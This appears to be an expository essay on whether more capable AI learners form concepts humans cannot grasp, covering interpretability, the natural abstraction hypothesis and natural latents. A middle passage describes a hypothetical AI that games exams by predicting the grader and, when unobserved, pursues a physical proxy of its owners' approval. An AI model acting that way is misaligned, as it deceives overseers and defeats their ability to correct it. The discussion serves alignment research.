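# Why more capable learners may form abstractions beyond human reach

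## What an abstraction is, and three ways one can be out of human reach

An abstraction is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what matters for a particular prediction or choice. People use abstractions constantly, as in the words "apple", "debt" and "temperature". Machine-learning systems form them too, since no program can store the world atom by atom. A system with more data, more computing power, other sensors or other goals than people have might sort the world into categories that people do not use. AI researchers and philosophers of science have approached differently the questions of whether it would and whether people could learn those categories if they tried. They also often mean different things when they call a concept "alien" or "beyond us".

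### The apple and its summary

The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* puts an atomically precise description of an apple at roughly 10^25 degrees of freedom, meaning that it takes about that many separate numbers to specify the state of every atom. Someone who wants to catch the apple needs little more than six numbers, three for its position and three for its momentum.

Let x be the full list of positions and momenta of the apple's atoms. The summary f(x) keeps only the centre of mass R and the total momentum P. If the apple has mass M and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then (ignoring the air) the apple's position t seconds later is R + (P/M)t + ½gt². The formula uses nothing else from x. More generally, f is a good abstraction for predicting some quantity y when the summary predicts y about as well as the full description does, so that p(y | f(x)) ≈ p(y | x). Whether f is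 a good abstraction therefore depends on y. For example, R and P are useless for predicting whether the apple will taste sweet, and a summary for that purpose would keep the sugar content instead.

Replacing 10^25 numbers with six is a compression of more than a million billion billion to one. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) makes much the same comparison, between the idealised mass in a physics problem and the trillions of atoms in a real mass, and treats compression as the first property of any abstraction.

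A learner is any system, human or machine, that builds abstractions from data to predict or act. Examples include a child learning to catch and a neural network trained to predict the next frame in videos of flying apples. A single frame contains only pixel values, not the apple's momentum. Momentum is a latent variable here, a quantity that a model infers and uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly.

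Inside the network, each input produces a pattern of activity, and the pattern that encodes the input is a representation. It takes some care to establish that a given pattern represents, say, the apple's height. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three tests:

- Information: a separate small model, called a probe, can recover the height from the pattern.
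- Use: if an experimenter removes the height information, the network's predictions get worse.
- Misrepresentation: if the experimenter copies in the height information from a different video, the network predicts as though the apple were at that other height.

A network can pass the first test but fail the second, because activity may correlate with height without affecting the output. The usual word for an abstraction that a mind or model holds is "concept".

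Capacity is how much information and computation a learner can use to model the world. A network with very little capacity might learn only that apples are lower in the next frame than in this one, which is wrong for any apple moving upward. With more capacity, it can track momentum. With vastly more, it could keep summaries of the apple that are much finer than any people use, or summaries of a kind no one has thought of.

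### Three meanings of "beyond human reach"

Some concepts are out of reach only because nobody has thought of them yet. In the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised experts, and AlphaGo went on to win. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that the move was based on a general pattern on the board that the program had learned and people had not. The paper writes M for the set of machine concepts and H for the set of human ones, so such a pattern belongs to M − H, the machine concepts that humans lack.

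A concept can leave M − H when people learn it. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. The concepts were "alien, but learnable". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that Go players have also improved since AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategy. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a fairly clean test of whether someone has grasped such a concept. The tester shows the person board positions they have not seen, asks how the concept applies to each, and compares the answers with the values the machine computes.

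Other concepts are unwieldy: an unaided person cannot hold them in mind, whether or not someone has already written them down. Some are unwieldy because of their size. Every entry in the atomic description of the apple is an ordinary number, but nobody could keep more than a handful in mind at once, partly because working memory is limited. Others are unwieldy because they are strange. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can derive how many faces, edges and vertices it has and describe its symmetries, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube. Boudry and colleagues call this a failure of imaginative access, and they stress how much people get done in spite of such failures. No climate scientist can model the climate in their head, but none needs to, because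 computers do the calculations. Probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the community as a whole does.

An abstraction might also be inexpressible, meaning that no human terms would capture it even with unlimited time, notation, instruments and help. Boudry and colleagues call this representational closure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that any finite mind has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Colin McGinn, also a philosopher, conjectured more specifically that people understand things by breaking them into basic elements that interact in lawlike ways, and that some things, above all consciousness, cannot be understood this way.

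It is not obvious that a concept inside a neural network could ever be inexpressible. Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have a natural-language description, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. The network's arithmetic is also a complete description of everything it computes, in symbols that people invented, but as they also point out, nobody counts having that arithmetic as understanding. So "inexpressible" probably has to mean something weaker for a network's concepts, namely that no description much shorter than the arithmetic would do. An inexpressible concept in this sense differs little from a very unwieldy one.

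Writers often offer evidence for one of these conditions as evidence for another. Boudry and colleagues find this mistake in McGinn's work. McGinn argues that the correct theory of how brains give rise to minds is inaccessible to the human intellect, which is a claim about what people can express. But his evidence is largely that people feel intensely confused when they think about the matter. Quantum mechanics produces the same confusion, yet physicists have an extremely accurate theory of it. With practice they even develop a feel for it, and an expert can often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation. Boudry and colleagues find that the linguist Noam Chomsky similarly wavers between problems that science cannot solve and solutions that people cannot comprehend.

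Superhuman performance by an AI is a good reason to expect that it uses concepts people haven't discovered, but it doesn't show that people could never learn them. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between machines and people to widen as machines get stronger, because "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't". They conclude that people should coin new words and learn the machines' concepts.

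The optimists' evidence also has a gap. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts that were both new and teachable, so we can't tell from their success with four grandmasters how much of AlphaZero's play rests on concepts that would have failed the teachability filter. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial visitors 40,000 years ago who wrongly conclude that creatures adapted to slow speeds and weak gravity could never understand curved space-time. The example is a good answer to armchair pessimism, but the history of physics is a similarly selected sample, since every theory on the list of past successes is one that humans managed to find. Boudry and colleagues also demand that anyone who calls a problem permanently closed to us show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators would help. Nobody can meet that demand, so confident pessimism is hard to justify, but the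 question remains open. They guess that if human understanding has a limit, reaching it will feel like getting bogged down in a swamp rather than hitting a wall, with each advance taking more effort than the last.

### Olah's curve

In AI, the worry about alien concepts goes back largely to a sketch by Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes internally and describe it in terms people can follow. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described Olah's sketch in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), warning that the post was an interpretation and might not match Olah's beliefs exactly.

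The sketch plots how interpretable a model is against how strong it is. The line starts high, falls, rises and then falls again, and Hubinger reports a reason for each stretch. It starts high because simple models such as linear regression just multiply each input by a coefficient, which anyone can read, and add up the results. It falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts their task calls for, so they use confused approximations. An apple detector of this kind might respond to a mixture of redness, roundness and kitchen tables. The line rises as more capacity makes the concepts cleaner. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, for example. Olah expected this improvement to continue until roughly human-level performance, and then to stop as models moved on to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

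Hubinger attributed the final fall in interpretability to having an unaided human do the interpreting. With an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants, interpretability might level off or keep rising. So Hubinger read "alien" as closer to unwieldy than to inexpressible, though the sketch itself is compatible with any of the three meanings.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the dip in the middle exists in language models. In an exchange in the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Nanda observes that transformers (the network design behind today's language models) are easier to interpret when they have a single layer than when they are large, whereas Olah had found tiny image models very hard to interpret. The post suggests that one-layer transformers might belong on the high part of the curve to the left of the dip,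 with the large models of the day still in the dip. That would reconcile Nanda's observation with the curve, but unless someone can say in advance where on the axis a given model sits, the curve can fit almost any observation.

Olah joined the discussion and asked people not to take the graph too seriously. It came from a talk in about 2017, and even then it was "a vague intuition". It was based on a few informal observations of image classifiers. A model that reads handwritten digits with no hidden layer (no stage of processing between input and output) is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, are perhaps slightly easier than that, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

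Olah also listed several rival explanations for the pattern. Weak models may have confused concepts, as in the original sketch. They may instead overfit, memorising quirks of a small dataset. They may rely more on superposition, in which a network stores several features across the same neurons, so that each neuron looks muddled even though the features are clean. Or the pattern may be peculiar to vision. Olah suspected a mixture, with superposition as the main factor in language models. If superposition is behind the dip, the dip reflects how a network stores its concepts and is only weak evidence of whether the concepts are any good.

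Later measurements give mixed results. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used more than 120,000 human responses to measure how well people could understand individual units in nine vision models. None of the recent models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, the last and clearest model on Olah's list. So in vision, at least, interpretability seems to have stopped improving long before models reached anything like general human ability. However, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dravid and colleagues from the same year, in which certain neurons that recur across models became more selective as the models grew, each responding more nearly to a single thing.

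Neither result tests the final fall at the right-hand end of the curve. A neuron that responds to exactly one thing may respond to something no person has a name for, and it would still be a success when selective neurons are counted. None of Olah's observations came from a model beyond human level. That fall is therefore a conjecture, and it would remain one even if the dip turned out to be real.

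That conjecture matters for a plan that Olah calls microscope AI. The builders of a powerful system would train it only to predict, inspect its internals to see what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, instead of deploying the system to act in the world. The plan works only as far as people can understand what they find. Olah thought it unlikely to be competitive with systems that act, but the hope of learning from a model's internals has persisted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives this hope as one reason to do interpretability. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) credits interpretability with some success so far in recovering biological concepts from models of proteins, but objects that it explains the model and not the world.

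### Three positions

How far people will be able to follow more capable learners depends partly on where useful abstractions come from, and there are three main views. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that they depend on the learner, so a sufficiently different learner will have different ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that they are "a property of the territory", as *What is Abstraction?* puts it, and that a wide range of learners will find the same ones, including most human concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that learners arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, and may form different ones when those conditions change.

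## The view that useful abstractions depend on the learner

Which details a learner can safely leave out of an abstraction depends on its goals, what it can sense and how much computation it can do. Most arguments that a powerful AI would have alien concepts start from this observation.

### Abstraction as a trade-off

Suppose that when the world is in state x, a learner's sensors deliver the readings s(x). The learner compresses the readings into a summary f(s(x)) and uses the summary to predict or act. Let L be the loss from relying on that summary, C(f) the computation and memory it takes, and λ the price of each unit of them. The best summary is the one that minimises

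E[L(f(s(x)), x)] + λC(f),

where E is the average over the states in the learner's data. The best f therefore depends on the data, the loss, the price of computation and the sensors, and a change in any of them can move it.

Versions of this trade-off are well established. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) weighs the gain in expected utility against how far behaviour moves from a default. It argues that abstractions arise because a decision-maker with limited capacity cannot tell some things apart and so treats them as the same. Small samples and noisy signals can have the same effect as limited computing power. In *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints* (2020), the simplified map an agent uses to plan its path emerges from the agent's computing resources rather than being provided to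 it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines information relative to an observer. Its measure, epiplexity, is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data, among models the observer has the computing power to use. The same data can therefore be random to one observer and structured to another. For example, the output of a good cryptographic random-number generator follows entirely from a short seed, but it is noise to anyone without the computing power to recover the seed.

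*Abstractions are not Natural* gives a toy example. A board has 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white at random. A program moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. At the end, it scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. One program that always gets a perfect score has two rules for every pixel (flip it if it is wrong, move on if it is right), or 72 in all. Another sorts the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half" and needs only four rules. Training that penalises long programs should favour the four-rule program, while training without a penalty might well produce the 72-rule one.

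If the goal changes so that white pixels score on the outer rim and black ones score in the central 4 × 4 square, a short program needs the categories "rim" and "centre". The old categories no longer help. Of the 18 pixels in the top half, 8 are in the central square, the same proportion as on the whole board (16 of 36), so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict what colour it should be. The two sets of categories are non-nested, meaning that neither is a finer version of the other.

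### Two cameras

The essay's main argument begins with two systems that have the same goals and watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white one. The system with the colour camera may form the concept "blue", but the other will not. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis will presumably reply that the cameras explain this difference, so it doesn't count against the hypothesis.

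The essay then gives more cases that call for the same kind of reply. A tarantula that sat through lectures on Bulgarian history would not acquire the concept "Bulgaria", because it lacks the brain for it. Honeybees respond to a dance that signals nectar some distance away, but people had no such concept until they spent years studying bees. A defender must add a condition to answer each case, until the hypothesis covers only systems with similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. The essay warns that this comes close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which systems converge if they are "exactly the same in every respect". It also offers, half in jest, to answer any proposed natural abstraction with a system that lacks it.

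That challenge is rather too easy, because anyone can build a system with no concept of temperature by leaving out the thermometer and giving it no tasks that involve heat. It would be much harder to build one that matches people across a wide range of tasks and still lacks the concept. A commenter on the essay similarly notes that people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

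A language model's input differs more from human perception than a black-and-white camera's does. The model receives text as numbered fragments called tokens. As *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out, one common scheme turns the word "tree" into any of four unrelated tokens, depending on details such as capitalization, while the different meanings of "tree" share those tokens.

The same post argues that even a perfect predictor of human text would not learn quite the concept people want it to. People have some mental test for whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake will pass it. What people write depends on this test, so learning the test, mistakes included, improves a model's predictions of their writing much more than learning what really is a tree. The author expects a model's own best account of the world to drift further from the human one as the model grows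 more capable, though the model might keep a separate, more human-like set of concepts for predicting people. The author's remaining optimism rests largely on the chance that some abstractions are universal enough to appear in both accounts.

### The predictor that uses quantum fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, tried to identify where the two disagree. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis, and he gave Yudkowsky perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right about that.

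Much of the discussion below the post concerns a toy model, an AI that represents the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its simulation contains people, and so in a sense contains their concepts, but the AI never uses those concepts to reason. One commenter objected that such a capable system could surely switch to human concepts when it needed them, for example to answer a school physics question. A commenter playing devil's advocate replied that the AI would have no reason to. It could simulate the consequences of each sound its loudspeaker might make and pick the sound with the best result. In an exam, it could predict which answer the grader would mark as correct, treating the grader as another physical system.

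The trouble would come when someone gave the AI a goal, such as running a company in a way its owners would accept. While the owners are around to judge, the AI can predict their reactions. When nobody is watching, "what the owners would accept" has to refer to something in the AI's own model, and training may have tied the phrase to some physical correlate of approval, such as a pattern of sound waves in one room.

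The example is weak as a forecast because a real system has limited memory and computation. Just writing down the general quantum state of 300 two-state particles takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, which is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A learner would choose the quantum simulator if λ were zero in the trade-off above. The simulator also has no abstractions at all, rather than a rival set, so the example doesn't show which summaries a real system would use instead.

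Yudkowsky's comment under the post is milder than the toy model and probably a better argument. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a larger mismatch between AI and human concepts about what one can do with things, and a still larger one for reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on how the thinker works. An AI that has nothing like effort might lack that category and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective too.

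Another participant replied that human values help explain human behaviour, so an AI that predicts people well should represent those values explicitly. That seems right, but such an AI would represent our values as facts about us, and its own reflective concepts could still be quite different from ours.

### Getting past human level without passing through human concepts

Critics argue that abstractions can differ in many ways at once. They therefore object to reading Olah's curve, which has model strength as its one horizontal axis, as a path from confused concepts through human ones to alien ones. If concepts lay on a line from worse to better, a learner would have to pass through ours to get from below us to above us. With many dimensions, the sets of concepts that work exactly as well as ours form a surface, and our set is one point on it. An improving learner has to cross that surface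 somewhere, but it might do so far from our point.

Image classifiers provide some evidence that useful abstractions depend on the learner. Networks reached roughly human accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but on pictures chosen to fool them, their errors often don't look like human ones. Some errors are understandable, such as mistaking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion. Defenders of natural abstractions reply that the networks' high-level concepts are bad, and that the networks score well only because ImageNet is a narrow test. Comparing the networks with small children could test this. If a network's concepts are poor versions of adult ones, its mistakes should resemble a child's. If it does no worse than a child overall but makes different kinds of mistakes, there is probably more than one way to classify images equally well.

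The geometry shows only that a learner could miss human concepts. How likely that is depends on how many points on the surface are accurate and also require little memory. It is easy to invent a category that works nearly as well as "bird", such as one that excludes the ostrich and includes the platypus, but the exceptions take extra memory and bring no benefit. Penalizing memory use therefore rules out much of the surface, though nobody knows how much is left.

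### Chosen variables and human instruments

Even in physics, where a learner seems to have the least choice, describing a system by a few quantities requires deciding which microscopic states to count as the same. This is called coarse-graining, and each resulting group of states is a macrostate. Defenders of natural abstractions often cite a gas, whose energy, volume and number of particles summarise nearly everything anyone can predict about it, but a physicist has to coarse-grain to get from molecules to quantities like these. Boltzmann's entropy is k log W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic states in the macrostate, so different groupings give different entropies.

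*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) describes how a physicist chooses some large-scale variables and a resolution for each, then groups together the microscopic states whose rounded values all match. Other physicists may choose differently, and nothing in the motion of the molecules forces them to agree. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis conclude that if the observer's choices matter even for a gas, which is the best case for abstractions set by the world, they matter everywhere.

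The critics extend the argument to the data that AI systems learn from. Cameras record roughly the band of light that human eyes detect, at frame rates that suit human vision, and microphones cover the range of human hearing. People also decide what is worth photographing or writing about. Even satellite images, medical scans and protein structures come from instruments that people designed around their own theories. If models trained on such data become more alike, the reason may be that they share a human record of the world, rather than that they are converging on the world itself.

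This is a fair description of today's data, although many instruments detect things that humans can't sense, so human theories and interests shape the record more than human senses do. It also supports the view that useful abstractions depend on the learner, but it implies that, at least for now, a system trained on the human record should end up with concepts fairly close to ours.

### Goodman and Dupré

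Philosophers made similar arguments long before machine learning. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

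Goodman argued that mentioning a time in its definition does not make "grue" artificial, because whether a definition must mention a time depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" cover things examined before t that are blue and all other things that are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, which also mentions a time. Goodman's solution was that we trust "green" because people have used it in so many past predictions. On that account, a learner with another history could reasonably prefer other categories.

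Goodman showed that data alone do not determine whether a learner should use "green" or "grue", but the learner's sensors can make one concept easier to detect than the other. A camera can detect green without a clock, while a grue detector would need a clock and a way to find out when someone first examined the emerald. "Green" is therefore easier to detect for any learner with sensors much like a camera's.

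In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defended promiscuous realism, the view that there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things, each of which can pick out real similarities. Botanists traditionally placed onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping of little use to a cook. Timber merchants sell wood from some trees in both the pine and cypress families as "cedar" because the woods have similar uses. The merchants' category includes only part of each botanical family, but neither the merchants nor the botanists have made a mistake. So abstractions can depend on the learner's purposes without being arbitrary. Learners with other purposes may still be able to grasp them, as a botanist can by learning the timber trade.

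### From dependence to divergence

None of these arguments shows that capable learners will end up with different abstractions. The best abstraction may depend on the learner's circumstances and still stay the same over the whole range that matters. In the pixel game, suppose each rule subtracts λ points from the score. The four-rule program beats the 72-rule one for any λ above zero. It also beats a program that does nothing as long as λ is below 4.5, because an untouched random board is worth 18 points on average, against 36 for perfect play. The learner's budget could therefore vary enormously without changing the best categories, although a change of goal replaced them at once.

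Coarse-graining is similar. A cubic centimetre of argon has an entropy of about 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and measuring one of the large-scale variables a million times more finely would change that by about 20 bits. Choosing different variables might change it much more, but coarse-grainings also differ in how well they predict, and physicists can measure the difference. Shalizi and Moore compare the argon's internal energy with the full state of its molecules in *What Is a Macrostate?*. Describing the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) help to predict its value a millisecond later. About half of the information in the full molecular state helps with prediction a nanosecond ahead, and practically none helps a millisecond ahead.

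Shalizi and Moore also give a procedure for finding the best grouping. An observer first chooses what to measure, and then treats two histories as the same state exactly when they give the same probabilities for all future measurements. For any choice of measurements, there is a unique coarsest grouping that predicts as well as the complete history. The physics determines this grouping, which may differ from the observer's initial categories. In some liquid crystals, for example, the rod-shaped molecules look the same from either end. A physicist who recorded which end pointed which way would find that this was pure chance, and could drop the distinction without predicting any worse.

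The observer still chooses the measurements. Descriptions of a fluid by its local densities and by its overall averages are both correct, and Shalizi and Moore say they coexist because they answer different questions. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy* similarly denies that Boltzmann's entropy is subjective, because that entropy gives an objective answer to a question that interests people. A learner with other questions could get different but equally objective answers. The learner-dependent view therefore still holds, but in a weaker form, because once a question is chosen, the learner has far less freedom than the number of possible groupings suggests.

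To conclude that this dependence leads to alien concepts, one would have to know how quickly the best abstractions change as learners become less alike. *Abstractions are not Natural* reports a suggestion from the researcher Alex Altair that small differences in goals might change abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in abstractions might require exponentially different goals. Testing this would require a measure of the distance between two goals and another of the distance between two sets of abstractions. The essay reports a search for work of this kind that found none.

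## The view that the world fixes useful abstractions

Defenders of natural abstractions agree that a learner's goals and sensors affect which details it can ignore. They think the physical world still settles most of the question, because only a small part of the information about any system ever reaches anything else. Wentworth set out this view in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which splits the hypothesis into three claims:

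- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

What counts as "far away" depends on the system. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, suggests a few centimetres for a fly and thousands of kilometres for the sun.

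Even if all three claims are true, an AI could have concepts that no person has. People who have always lived on an island near the equator may have no concept of snow, but they would soon learn it if they went somewhere snowy. Wentworth expects people to be able to learn an AI's unfamiliar concepts in much the same way, at least until AIs run on hardware so large that their summaries no longer fit in a human brain. Even then, people could refer to such a summary. Nobody can hold in mind the full statistical pattern of DNA that a species of tree shares, but biologists can talk about it, estimate it and ask what could be predicted from it. The hypothesis therefore allows for concepts that nobody has thought of and concepts too large to hold in mind, but it leaves little room for concepts that people couldn't express.

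### Why most details stop mattering

Wentworth's case for abstractability is that noise and chaos destroy most information as it spreads. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, each collision magnifies any uncertainty about where they were, so even an observer who starts with very precise measurements soon cannot tell where any particular ball is. Only the energy, the volume and the number of balls stay fixed, which is why those three quantities summarised the gas in the previous section so well. Similarly, the atoms of one gear in a gearbox jostle in many ways, but the other gears respond only to its angle of rotation.

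Scientific practice gives the claim some support. A sled's speed down a hill could conceivably depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but anyone who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed each time.

The same reasoning suggests that learners with different goals will track the same things. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse can predict effects of the cat's position and direction, but not of the movement of each hair. A bird watching from a tree would also rely on position and direction, because the effects of the hairs fade before they reach it. In the trade-off from the previous section, the loss L can vary a great deal between learners, but few features of the state x last long enough to affect any of them. A flea on the cat's back is close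 enough for the hairs to matter, so the argument works best for learners at a similar distance from the system.

It also limits the information a learner can use, but doesn't determine how the learner divides that information into concepts. A learner could track a gear's rotational velocity ω and temperature T, or it could track ω + T and ω − T (in suitable units) without losing information. Chan and colleagues therefore list as a separate claim that the abstractions learners use form a nearly discrete set, which includes ω and T but not the mixtures. They found no theorem that supports this claim.

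### Learning a word from two examples

Much of the evidence for shared abstractions comes from how quickly children learn words. In *Infants can use a few labeled examples to spark the acquisition of object categories*, Alexander LaTourrette and colleagues at Northwestern University showed infants six objects of a kind new to them. Infants who heard a name for all six ("Look at the dax!") learned the category, while those who heard no names did not. Infants who heard the name for only the first two objects did as well as those who heard it for all six.

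Two labels carry very little information. Suppose an infant can tell apart only 1,000 pictures. There are 2^1000 ways to divide them into daxes and non-daxes, and each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining ways, so ten labels would still leave 2^990. An infant who learns the word from two labels must have started with very few candidate meanings. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) concludes that a child does nearly all the work of identifying what a word could refer to before hearing it. On Wentworth's account, the child has already noticed the same patterns in the world that other people notice.

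But the short list of candidates might come from the child rather than the world. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe an account in which children learn words by eliminating hypotheses, ruling some out in advance because they match no concept the child has. An example, similar to Goodman's "grue", is the hypothesis that "dog" refers to dogs first seen before next Monday and to cats first seen after that. If human brains favour the same candidates because they share an evolutionary history, two people would understand each other quickly even if a machine understood neither. Fast word learning is therefore good evidence that people share abstractions, but only weak evidence that other learners share them. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that trained networks seem to contain many human concepts and to resemble each other, which the Platonic representation hypothesis generalises to capable networks.

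Human concepts probably also differ in how natural they are. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice may depend on human instincts and the evolutionary accidents that produced them. Wentworth has given at least an 85% chance that the hypothesis is true and the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less certain about human values themselves.

### Mediation and redundancy

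The mathematical work on the hypothesis centres on natural latents. Take two things an agent can observe, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that the agent uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for an agent that knows Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so p(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = p(x₁ | Λ) p(x₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after observing X.

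Temperature is the standard example. Suppose a gas has settled in a sealed container, and X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two chunks of it, each with a great many molecules and some distance apart. Temperature is redundant because measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of it. Temperature also mediates, because someone who knows it learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying the other. The speed of a single molecule is not redundant, because it can't be estimated from the other chunk. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* extends the idea to everyday categories, treating the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs.

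Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent R is redundant, then M determines R. In the exact case, redundancy means that R equals some function of X₁ and also some function of X₂. For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two functions are too. Since independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, R has a single value for each value of M.

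In practice both conditions hold only roughly. Let I(X₁; X₂ | M) be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows M, and suppose it is at most ε_med. Suppose also that either observable alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R. Then

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but ordinary information theory gives the same bound:

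H(R | M) = H(R | X₁, M) + I(R; X₁ | M)
≤ ε_red + I(X₁; X₂ | M) + I(R; X₁ | X₂, M)
≤ ε_red + ε_med + ε_red.

The middle line holds because R alone cannot give more information about X₁ than R and X₂ together. The last line holds because at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R remain once X₂ is known.

### A bit copied with errors

Let A be the result of a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1. Two devices copy A as X₁ and X₂, and each independently records the wrong value 1% of the time.

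A mediates between the copies exactly, because nothing else connects them. It is redundant only approximately. Someone who sees X₁ can be 99% sure of A, which leaves an uncertainty of

H(A | X₁) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits,

and X₂ leaves the same amount.

Suppose that another agent explains the copies with a different latent, B, which also mediates exactly. By the theorem, H(A | B) is at most 0 + 2 × 0.08, or about 0.16 bits. A coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so knowing B must remove at least 0.84 bits of it. An agent that knows B can therefore guess A correctly at least about 92% of the time.

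This is unavoidable because the copies agree about 98% of the time and share 0.86 bits of information, all of which B has to explain. If B usually left A a toss-up, then looking at X₁ would reveal A, which would in turn reveal X₂, so the copies would still be correlated given B. B could be the first copy itself, which matches A 99% of the time, or a record of both the coin and the day's weather, which gives A perfectly, but it could not be a record of the weather alone.

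### When one agent can be sure of translating

The theorem is relevant to translation between a person, Alice, and a machine, Bob. Suppose they assign the same probability to every joint outcome of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when her latent is natural.

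One direction follows at once. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines hers.

For the other direction, suppose that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could have. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because an agent that knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. So X₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural.

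If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept up to a change of labels. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those. They also hope that scientists could check for natural latents to tell which concepts will survive into later theories, a question philosophers discuss as convergent realism.

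The requirement that Alice's latent be natural is meant for the worst case. A real machine is unlikely to use a raw observation as its whole explanation of the world, so many human concepts that fail the requirement might still translate well.

### Limits of the guarantee

A more capable learner will generally violate the assumption that Alice and Bob predict the observables equally well. Suppose Bob saw the coin land before the devices copied it. The copies are already independent for Bob, so even a latent that never varies mediates between them, and he doesn't need a latent to explain A. The AI in the previous section that simulates quantum fields is an extreme case, because it would know the state of every molecule in the gas and have no use for temperature. The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires exact agreement on the observables. Alice and Bob don't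 have to agree about everything else, so the result could still apply to matters that people already predict about as well as a machine can. It is least useful where an AI predicts much better than people, which is also where alien concepts seem most likely.

There may also be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common quantity that accounts for all of the correlation between them. Many correlated things have no such quantity. For example, the parents' genes help explain why two siblings have similar heights, but nobody can work out those genes from one sibling's height. In the coin example, an error rate of 11% would leave half a bit of uncertainty after seeing either copy. The bound would then be a full bit, so it would guarantee nothing.

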